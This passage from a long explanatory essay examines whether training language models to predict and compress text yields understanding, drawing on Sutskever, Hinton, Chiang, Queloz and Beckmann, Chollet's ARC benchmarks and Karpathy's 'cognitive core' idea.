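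In a note to the card-catalogue essay, Shalizi writes that markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines all achieve feats beyond individual minds. He isn't sure that cultural traditions do. If large models do, he has "no idea what those feats might be", though he adds that we may find out.

He wrote that in April 2025. He grants that models produce new sentences and synthesis, so neither would settle the matter. Much stronger evidence would be a checkable result that specialists had tried and failed to get, with a record showing that the main idea came neither from the literature nor from the person typing the prompts. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and those proofs could be examined against this standard. Most human proofs only combine known techniques, so a defender who dismisses a model's proof on that ground would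 have to dismiss most human proofs too. A defender who would make the same objection to any result is no longer predicting anything about what models can't do.

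## The view that compressing text gives a model understanding

Shalizi treats compressing text mainly as a loss, because a model that smooths two contexts together discards whatever distinguished them. Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton think compression is how a model comes to understand anything. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-4, and Hinton, his former teacher, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. If they are right, premise 3 of the precedent argument is doubtful, because a model would keep what it has read in a form that no library does.

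### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever argued for this view in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in an interview that Thompson (2023) transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the culprit. A program that has to predict the name can improve its guess with shallow statistics, by favouring characters whom the book mentions often or the sort of person who tends to be guilty in such books. To do much better, it has to use clues such as who was in the house, who lied and who gained from the death. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

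He applied this to text in general. What people write depends on what has happened and on what they believe and want, so he called text "a projection of the world" (quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, 2023). He thinks a network that predicts text well will end up with some representation of whatever produced it. One of his examples was that a model trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, because people's writing contains enough information about colour.

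OpenAI had some early evidence for this view. A team that included Alec Radford trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labels marking the reviews as good or bad. One unit in the network nevertheless came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Tracking this helps with prediction because a pleased customer and an angry one will continue the same sentence differently. But a reviewer's mood is easy to detect, often from words such as "love" and "refund", while solving a murder takes many steps of inference. The argument from the novel shows that perfect prediction would require those steps, but a real network can fall well short of perfect prediction.

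### Whether prediction stops at human level

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that a program that predicts text could at best be as good as people, since people wrote the text. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the network could extrapolate from the people who do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This answer is rather weak, because nothing in the training text would correct a wrong guess about what an imaginary person would do.

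The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a better argument the same year: writing a text can be much easier than predicting it. A textbook writer can multiply the primes 103 and 149 and write "15,347 = 103 × 149", but a program that has read as far as the equals sign must factorise 15,347 to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise the result. The internet also contains games between chess programs that no human can beat, and anyone who could predict those moves perfectly would play as well as the programs do.

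So the goal that developers set in training is not capped at human ability, but models may not reach it, and Sutskever now sounds less confident about how close they get. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope worse with cases unlike those they trained on.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

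Claude Shannon laid out the mathematical link between prediction and compression in 1948. A *bit* is one choice between two options. Three bits can identify one of eight equally likely tokens, each with probability 1/8. With sixteen equally likely tokens, each probability halves to 1/16, and identifying one takes four bits. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", encoding that word takes 0.15 bits. A program that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would need 15.6 bits for the same word. The model saves nearly all of these bits because the start of the sentence nearly determines how it ends.

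A file can't contain 0.15 of a bit. *Arithmetic coding* gets round this by rounding once for the whole message:

1. The program starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1.
2. It divides this range among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. "Paris" might get everything from 0 to 0.9.
3. It divides that part in the same way for the following token. If a full stop has a probability of 0.5 and comes first in the order, the range from 0 to 0.45 remains.
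4. At the end, it writes down the shortest string of binary digits that picks out a range lying wholly inside the remaining one. Here that string is 00, which stands for 0 to 0.25.

A second copy of the same model can recover the tokens from the number by making the same divisions and checking which part the number falls into each time. The width of the last range is the product of the tokens' probabilities, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This corresponds to 1.15 bits, the sum of the bits for the two tokens, and rounding adds at most two bits however long the message is.

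The training penalty, −log p, is the code length in different units. For "Paris", the penalty of 0.1 uses natural logarithms, and the code length of 0.15 bits uses base 2. When training lowers a model's average penalty, it also shortens the compressed file that the model could produce.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. At Chinchilla's rate, a detective novel of 100,000 words takes up roughly 400,000 bits. If there are eight equally plausible suspects, a program that hasn't followed the plot needs three bits to encode the murderer's name, and one that has solved the case needs almost none. Solving the murder therefore shortens the compressed file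 by less than one part in 100,000. Small savings like this can still add up over trillions of tokens, since keeping track of who knows what helps a little in many texts. But learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases saves far more, and a model can predict well on average while missing most of the plots.

### Pictures, speech and a theorem

The more surprising results came from images and speech, on which Chinchilla had trained little or not at all. Delétang and colleagues converted small greyscale patches of photographs and short speech recordings into a form the model could read. In the full results, it compressed the images to 48.0 per cent of their original size and the speech to 21.0 per cent, while the paper's abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the data more than formats designed for the purpose. PNG reduced the images to 58.5 per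 cent and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent.

This is a problem for the library view, since a library of books doesn't help compress a recording of someone's voice. Chinchilla must have learned a more general skill from text, that of picking up a pattern from the data in its context and continuing it. Small networks that Delétang and colleagues had trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this, and roughly doubled the size of the images. But the skill may be a basic one, because neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a program can exploit that without identifying what the photograph shows. When the team had Chinchilla fill in the right half of a photograph, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's.

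These figures also exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so sending them with the compressed gigabyte would mean sending about 140 times the original data. With the model included, the compression saves space only on a much larger amount of text.

Gzip can fill in a photograph because a compressor can also be used to make predictions. A program can try each possible next symbol, see how much longer the compressed file becomes, and give high probabilities to the symbols that add little length. Predictors made this way have been poor, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) gives a reason. It proves that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within two bits per text, to *monotone* compressors, which preserve alphabetical order, so that if one text comes before another, its code does too.

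The order matters because texts with the same beginning are next to each other when sorted alphabetically. A monotone compressor keeps their codes together too, and the share of all possible codes that they fill gives the probability of that beginning. Dividing the share for "The capital of France is Paris" by the share for "The capital of France is" gives the probability that "Paris" comes next.

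Other compressors can scatter the codes, and then this method fails. A compressor can shorten "15,347 = 103 × 149" by storing only the two primes and multiplying them to recover the rest, but this doesn't help a reader who has reached the equals sign predict the primes. Mazor and colleagues proved that some texts compress perfectly even though no practical predictor can predict them well, provided that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying large primes seems to be, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Predicting text token by token can therefore be harder than compressing it, which supports Sutskever's case about what the training goal requires. However, the theorem is about the length of codes and doesn't show whether a program with short codes understands anything.

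### More text than the parameters can hold

In a television interview that Digital Scholarship reproduces, Hinton pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, or parameters, and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He thought this suggested that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Another explanation is that chatbots learn from more language than people do. Sutskever estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and developers now train models on roughly ten thousand times as many.

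Hinton argues that a network without room to store everything separately has to store what different things have in common, and that this lets it produce analogies. In several talks he has described asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and more neutrons set more neutrons free. Somebody may have written the comparison down before, so one good answer doesn't prove much.

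Researchers can measure how much room a model has. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of random symbols. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model that can encode them in fewer bits than usual must have stored them. The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much more data the models received. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) instead measured how many facts models stored from invented biographies, which included details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored about two bits of facts per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it had appeared 100 times.

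Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token.

| | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The training text as it stands | 480 trillion | 60 terabytes |
| The training text at Chinchilla's rate for Wikipedia | 40 trillion | 5 terabytes |
| What a trillion parameters can memorize, at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 trillion | 450 gigabytes |
| Facts in a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each | 2 trillion | 250 gigabytes |
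| English Wikipedia at Chinchilla's rate | 20 billion | 2.5 gigabytes |

The parameters have room for less than a tenth of the training text, even after very good compression. Morris and colleagues got their capacity figures from models with fewer than seven million parameters, so the true figure for a model with a trillion could be different. But the parameters still couldn't be a copy of the training text. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which limits the model to 16 trillion bits, and the compressed text takes up 40 trillion.

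They could easily contain a copy of part of it, though. English Wikipedia would fit about 180 times over, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters have room for all the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks together. Real models probably use their space less well than this, because Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models store fewer facts when their training data includes worthless text. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and 100 appearances of each fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. Putting a label such as a site's name in front of the useful passages raised this to half.

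Morris and colleagues came closest to testing Hinton's idea directly when they moved from random strings to real text. They compared how many bits it took to encode a passage with the trained model and with a larger model trained on a much wider range of text. They counted as memorization only the bits the trained model saved beyond what the larger model saved. Models memorized particular passages until they reached their capacity. When the training text grew past that point, they memorized less of it and began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. This supports Hinton's idea, but these patterns include anything the larger model could also predict, from rules of arithmetic to clichés.

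The effect of limited space on a model depends on the content. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes up about two megabytes, while the rule for long multiplication fits in a paragraph. Limited space therefore favors learning the rule, which also lets the model multiply far larger numbers than any in the table. The birth dates of 810,000 people take up about 1.5 megabytes, but no rule generates them, so a model can save space only by losing some of them. Hinton seems to be right about content like multiplication, while Farrell and Shalizi, who expect rare information to be lost, seem to be right about the birth dates of obscure people.

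### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

If compression produces understanding, models that compress text better should do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, checked this with 31 public models from 2023 and 2024. They collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress this text, and compared this with its average score on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost along a straight line. This held across developers, sizes and designs.

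A correlation this strong makes it hard to dismiss compression as irrelevant to what models can do, but it would also appear if good compression and good scores had the same cause. A developer with more computing power and cleaner data will get a model that both predicts and answers better, and the study can't distinguish this from compression itself improving the scores. Some of the benchmarks, such as the quiz questions of TriviaQA, also test breadth of knowledge. Watson would probably have done well on them, so a high score there is no evidence against the library view. The results for programming and mathematics are better evidence of capability.

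Huang and colleagues mainly studied models that had been through only the first stage of training, because later training makes a model a worse general compressor. They assumed, as many did at the time, that a model's intelligence is more or less fixed after that stage. Developers have since improved models a great deal by training them on problems with checkable answers. This training can make a model better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting web pages.

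A system can also produce short codes by looking things up. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extended the measure to systems with tools, search and rules, and counted how many bits each component saves. Given the right document, a system needs fewer bits to encode the answer, just as it would if it understood the subject. A low count therefore doesn't show whether the system worked out the answer or read it in the document. Compression doesn't require broad knowledge either. A small network with no earlier training has solved some ARC puzzles, which use abstract patterns on coloured grids, by compressing them one at a time.

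### The blurry JPEG

Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), from which Farrell and colleagues took their comparison, begins with a photocopier error. In 2013 a German building company copied a floor plan on which three rooms had different areas, and the copy listed all three as 14.13 square metres. The machine had saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of the page once. The copy was sharp, so nothing appeared to be missing. Chiang argues that a language model's false statements are the same type of error, because the model fills gaps left by compression with plausible text.

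Delétang and colleagues could still restore every file exactly, because arithmetic coding stores, alongside the model, the bits that correct the model's guesses. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has the model but not those bits. In a construction that Mazor and colleagues use in their proof, a decoder that receives random bits instead of a real code writes out a sample of text that is likely according to the predictor. A chatbot's answer is much like that sample. Chance makes little difference when the context and the parameters determine the next word, as with "Paris", but the decoder still writes something fluent when they don't.

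Chiang accepted that compression can lead to understanding, since the best way to compress a file with a million sums in it is to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator. But he argued that GPT-3 hadn't worked out those principles. It could add two-digit numbers but was right only about a tenth of the time with five digits, although the web has clear explanations of how to carry a one. He also thought that people are too easily impressed by paraphrase. They associate word-for-word recital with students who learn by rote, so a model that paraphrases because its copy of the text is too blurred to recite exactly seems to them to have understood it.

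The point about paraphrase still holds, but the one about arithmetic was a factual claim about one model, and later models add five-digit numbers easily. That counts against Chiang's conclusion by his own standard. Some of the improvement, though, comes from further training on mathematics and from letting models write out their working, so the improvement doesn't show that predicting web text would have been enough.

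### Shannon and Solomonoff

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that models do the wrong kind of compression. The digits of π illustrate the distinction. Each digit comes up about a tenth of the time, and the previous digits give no statistical hint about the next one. A compressor in Shannon's tradition, which relies on how often things occur, can't shorten the sequence of digits, but a short program can print any number of them.

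In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that would find such programs. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far by 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Its prediction is the weighted vote of these programs. No computer can do this in full, but some researchers have argued that training a language model approximates it.

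Zenil and colleagues argue that compressing text does not give a model understanding, because the training penalty rewards matching the probabilities in the text and does not favour short programs. They tested 26 versions of models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a large set of small programs, and compared them with a simple code that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. A predictor that gave this code a tenth of the weight in its predictions could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over longer sequences, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

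Language models did worse than counting, perhaps partly because they gave some of their probability to continuations that the programs never produce. A person shown an unexplained string of digits might also take a while to see what was allowed. The result still counts against the claim that a language model comes close to ideal prediction. It doesn't rule out Sutskever's claim that prediction uncovers a good deal of what produced the text, since people understand many things without coming close to Solomonoff's ideal.

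Zenil and colleagues also limit their conclusion by accepting that a network may learn procedures internally and by exempting the newest systems. They describe these systems, including two called Fable and Astra, as neurosymbolic, meaning that the systems combine networks with explicit programs and rules. If that description is right, the objection no longer applies to the best systems now in use.

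### Kepler and the stenographer

A zip program can compress a physics textbook, and nobody thinks it has learned any physics. This seems to refute Sutskever's view that compressing text gives a model understanding. Queloz and Beckmann give probably the best reply in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), though they concede part of the objection.

Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced those records to three laws, one of which is that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. A stenographer could also have greatly compressed Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws let us predict where Venus will be next month.

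Queloz and Beckmann measure this with two lengths. L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model M, such as a set of laws, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data D once the reader has the model. Someone trying to understand a subject looks for the model that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M),

where λ is the weight on simplicity. A physicist who hopes for a single law will set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the particulars of a culture will set it lower.

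As an invented example, suppose Brahe made 1,000 observations at 40 bits each, or 40,000 bits in total, and λ is 1.

| | Model, L(M) | Data given the model, L(D\|M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahe's catalogue | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Shorthand | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 |
| Kepler's laws | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Kepler's laws take longer to write down than the key to the shorthand, but each observation then needs only a small correction. The total length includes both the rules and whatever is written using them. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". This makes the dictionary as short as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and any real argument soon becomes unreadable.

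Kepler and the stenographer also differ in the kind of regularity they use, which the table doesn't show. A better shorthand might one day match Kepler's total, but it would still use patterns in how Brahe wrote, whereas Kepler used a pattern in how planets move. Shorthand will work equally well on any other catalogue in the same notation, while Kepler's laws will work on a planet that Brahe never saw. A zip program is like the stenographer. The repeated strings and common letters it finds are real patterns in the file, but not in whatever the file describes.

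Queloz and Beckmann reject the slogan that understanding is compression. They think understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, good enough to predict new cases. A car mechanic has such a model of an engine, while a learner who has memorized "pull over if the gauge is red" doesn't. Anyone who can predict well can also compress well, so Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. Good compression is evidence of understanding, but other things can produce similar compression.

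A language model that writes correct English has captured the structure of the language, which is much deeper than repeated strings. Whether it has also captured the structure of what the sentences are about can differ from one subject to another, so people should ask about each subject separately. The same model could be like Kepler in arithmetic and like the stenographer in an area of tax law where it has only learned how such documents usually sound. Premise 3 would then be true of some of the subjects the model covers and false of the rest.

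Queloz and Beckmann also explain why a model's understanding, if it has any, would differ so much from ours. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, and they find out by asking others to explain themselves. Human understanding therefore has to fit into a conversation or a lesson, which favours a few general principles. Next-token training rewards only accuracy, so they expect it to produce what they call *opaque understanding*, which means making good predictions from a model too complicated for anyone to state or teach.

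### Five signs of understanding

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so Queloz and Beckmann list five signs that people rely on when they decide whether someone understands a subject:

- **Principled explanation.** The person can state briefly what lies behind the facts.
- **Accurate prediction.** The person can say in advance what new data will look like.
- **Success on hard cases.** The person can solve difficult problems of a sort they haven't met before.
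- **Handling counterfactuals.** The person can say what would happen if conditions were different.
- **Patterned error.** The person's mistakes follow from a wrong or simplified assumption. Newton's laws, for example, get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, always in the same direction.

Queloz and Beckmann say that these signs work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without understanding. That qualification matters most when the sign is a clear explanation. A student who explains clearly why the Moon causes tides usually understands it. But an encyclopedia can also contain a clear explanation without understanding it, and a language model trained on thousands of them could produce another from their wording alone.

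Models are trained to predict text, and Huang and colleagues found that they can do so even when the text is too recent for them to have seen. In 2023, however, Sutskever called unreliability the biggest obstacle to making models useful, and mentioned mistakes that nobody would expect from a person. Such mistakes suggest that models rely on different, and possibly shallower, regularities than people do.

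Hard cases and counterfactuals are better tests of a language model's understanding than explanations, since the right answer is less likely to be in the training text. If the numbers or a rule in a familiar problem change, a model that has found the problem's structure should still get the right answer, while one that has only learned how such problems usually end will tend to give the old one.

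## The view that knowledge and intelligence are separate

The software engineer François Chollet tests AI systems on problems whose answers shouldn't be in their training text. He co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had been comparing AI systems by skill, or how well a system does a particular task. Developers can raise a system's skill almost without limit by giving it more data or more built-in rules, so Chollet thought high skill was weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, or "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks" in the wording of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*.

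Without its weights and averages, his formula is roughly

intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalizing depends on how much the test differs from what the system practised on. Prior knowledge is the useful information a system has before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two people who have never played cards learn a game to the same standard, one in 10 rounds and the other in 1,000. The quick learner needed a hundredth of the experience, so by this measure they are about a hundred times as intelligent, at least at this game. A program that has stored the right move for every possible hand would beat them both, but its intelligence would be zero because it never has to generalize, and the difficulty of generalizing is the top of the fraction.

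The formula helps explain why wide knowledge is impressive in a person. People have roughly the same number of hours to learn, so someone who knows far more than everyone else has probably learned more per hour. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which trains on thousands of times as many words as anyone hears in a lifetime.

Barzun drew a similar distinction between intellect and intelligence, but Chollet's comes with a test. Chollet's distinction also supports the precedent argument better than the library comparison does. Even if premise 3 is false and a model's breadth is quite unlike a library's, a large store of knowledge can raise scores without raising intelligence. But intelligence in Chollet's sense isn't the same as capability. A program that had memorized enough cases could do a tax adviser's job without being very intelligent by his formula, so breadth could still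 give a model a good deal of capability.

Chollet once went much further. In June 2024 he told the physicist Sean Carroll that language models are large curves fitted to data points and "cannot invent anything", because they only fill the gaps between those points. He said they look creative because no user has read everything they trained on. He added that developers had to correct the models' mistakes one query at a time, whereas an intelligent system would need only a single explanation to fix a whole class of mistakes. He thought programs could be inventive if they searched a wide range of possible solutions, as genetic algorithms do by varying candidates at random and keeping the best.

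### Coloured grids and games without instructions

Chollet's test is called ARC, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe three of the rules:

- Shift every object one square to the right, except for its bottom and right edges.
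- Shrink the large object and give it the colour of the scattered dots.
- Extend the green line until it meets the red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

The puzzles' rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so a solver who has read a whole library should have little advantage over a child. Because each puzzle has its own rule, nobody can prepare by memorizing answers.

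Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2, but up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person could still fail many. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and they lose marks for taking more actions than people need.

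GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on the first version of the test in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which writes out long working before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet called the result "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

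This history is good evidence for his distinction. Models came to know far more between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but gained only five points. They gained at least seventy points between GPT-4o and o3, when the main change was in how the model used what it knew.

Each new version of the test brought scores back down. o3 managed 1 to 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, neither of those two models reached even half of one per cent on the games. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models get lost there because they are "reliant on memorization and retrieval". The scores then rose very fast, as ARC Prize's *Results* page records:

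| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

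The GPT-6 score depends heavily on what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with its standard setup, in which GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's own setup, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports. That makes sense for ranking models against one another, but the higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember their reasoning between moves.

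In that second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had tested around 500 members of the public and expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The number of actions corresponds to experience in Chollet's formula, so on these games Astra learned more efficiently than people do.

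There are two reasons to discount this result a little. The run cost more than $17,000, while people received about $13 per game attempted, although the formula doesn't count money. The more important reason is that the models may have practiced on similar games. In February 2026 Chollet had predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted the test as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2, according to a post quoted in a forum thread with intenex. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, that training also belongs in the formula's denominator, and the models' advantage over people shrinks or disappears.

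Chollet now says progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, and he has brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In a post that Chollet reviewed, the foundation called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

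His distinction has held up better than his prediction about language models. He could reply that he meant plain next-token predictors, and that today's models combine prediction with the kind of search he recommended. That is a reasonable defence of what he said in 2024, but it means his claim that language models couldn't invent doesn't cover the systems people now call by that name.

### A network that had read nothing

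Liao and Gu tested how little knowledge a puzzle solver needs. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, against billions or more in a language model, and no training at all before it receives a puzzle. It then works on that puzzle alone:

1. The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including a guess at the missing answer.
2. The program estimates how many bits it would take to describe the known grids using the network. These bits cover the network's input and any corrections to its output. The missing grid costs nothing, because there is nothing to match.
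3. The program adjusts the network and its input to bring this number down, and repeats the process 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
4. Whatever the network then draws in the empty grid is its answer.

CompressARC works because a short description of the examples will probably use the hidden rule, and a network that uses the rule will also apply it to the empty grid. It solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent after training on much of the internet, though on a different set of puzzles.

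A solver can do without a large store of knowledge, but CompressARC still had some. Liao and Gu designed it to treat a rotated, mirrored or recoloured puzzle as the same puzzle, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one square. In Chollet's formula, these hand-built features are prior knowledge. A brute-force search through possible rules, with no learning, had solved 40 per cent of a private set. A score of 20 per cent therefore doesn't require much intelligence, and the method would be hard to extend to subjects where nobody knows in advance which patterns matter.

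### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wants to apply the same separation to language models. His proposed *cognitive core* is "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. It would keep the ability to think and would look up everything else. The essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed a similar model, the "pure-reasoner", a few weeks earlier. The software engineer Sean Goedecke imagines a version with three billion parameters or fewer, all devoted to reasoning and to finding and using facts.

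A model with three billion parameters would have to leave a lot out. At the two bits of facts per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could hold six billion bits if it stored nothing else. That is less than half of what they estimated for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Developers got good reasoning only by building enormous models, which is odd if reasoning doesn't need all the facts those models store. Karpathy explained this in a July 2024 post, reproduced in Willison (2024). He compared the first stage of training to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their opening words. The same passages contain examples of thinking, but these are "entangled" with knowledge. A chemist's account of why an experiment failed, for instance, contains a useful pattern of reasoning alongside the boiling points of solvents. Training penalizes errors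 on every token, so a model can't learn only the reasoning and skip the boiling points.

Karpathy proposed using a large model to rewrite the training text. The model learns from the original text, then produces cleaner examples from which a later model can learn to think without memorizing so much. That model helps write better examples for its successor, and so on. He suggested that with a perfect training set, even a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards. It might do slightly worse on a broad exam "because it won't remember all of its chemistry perfectly".

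Large models can also teach small ones directly. Ordinary text gives a small model one correct next token at a time, such as "five". A large model can supply its whole list of probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for "five" and 0.35 for "5", so the small model learns that "5" was also a good choice. Goedecke thinks this extra information partly explains why small models have become so good.

### Small models on mathematics and facts

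Some models already come close to Karpathy's description in one respect. OpenAI published scores for several of its 2025 models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on SimpleQA, a set of short closed-book factual questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 87.3% | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 92.1% | 6.7% |

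GPT-4.5, the largest chat model OpenAI had released, had the most factual knowledge of the three models but was the worst at mathematics. The best at mathematics was gpt-oss-20b, which has only about 21 billion parameters and had the least factual knowledge. This would be surprising in three people, since someone who can do competition mathematics has usually learned plenty of facts along the way.

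The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores understate what small models know about ordinary subjects. GPT-4.5 also lacked the other two models' training to work through problems at length, step by step, and a large model with that training can do well on both tests. A model can be strong in factual knowledge and weak in mathematics, or the reverse, but it doesn't have to give up one to gain the other.

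The same figures include a more awkward result for the cognitive core, which is supposed to look things up and so has to notice when it doesn't know them. The small gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to 91.4 per cent of the SimpleQA questions and almost never declined to answer.

Small models from 2026 also do well on some unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, at 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, equal to o3's best score from December 2024. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But on the games of ARC-AGI-3 it scored 2.55 per cent, and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent, when the best large models scored close to 100.

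The games need no encyclopedic knowledge, so the small models can't have failed for lack of facts. Large models may have had more training on similar tasks, or they may be better at keeping track of a long sequence of observations. Whatever the reason, a large model's extra parameters probably do more than store facts, and a developer who removed them to save space could unintentionally remove other abilities.

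### Removing memorized text from a model

A more direct way to test whether knowledge and reasoning are separate is to remove one of them from a working model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire came close to doing this with OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters.

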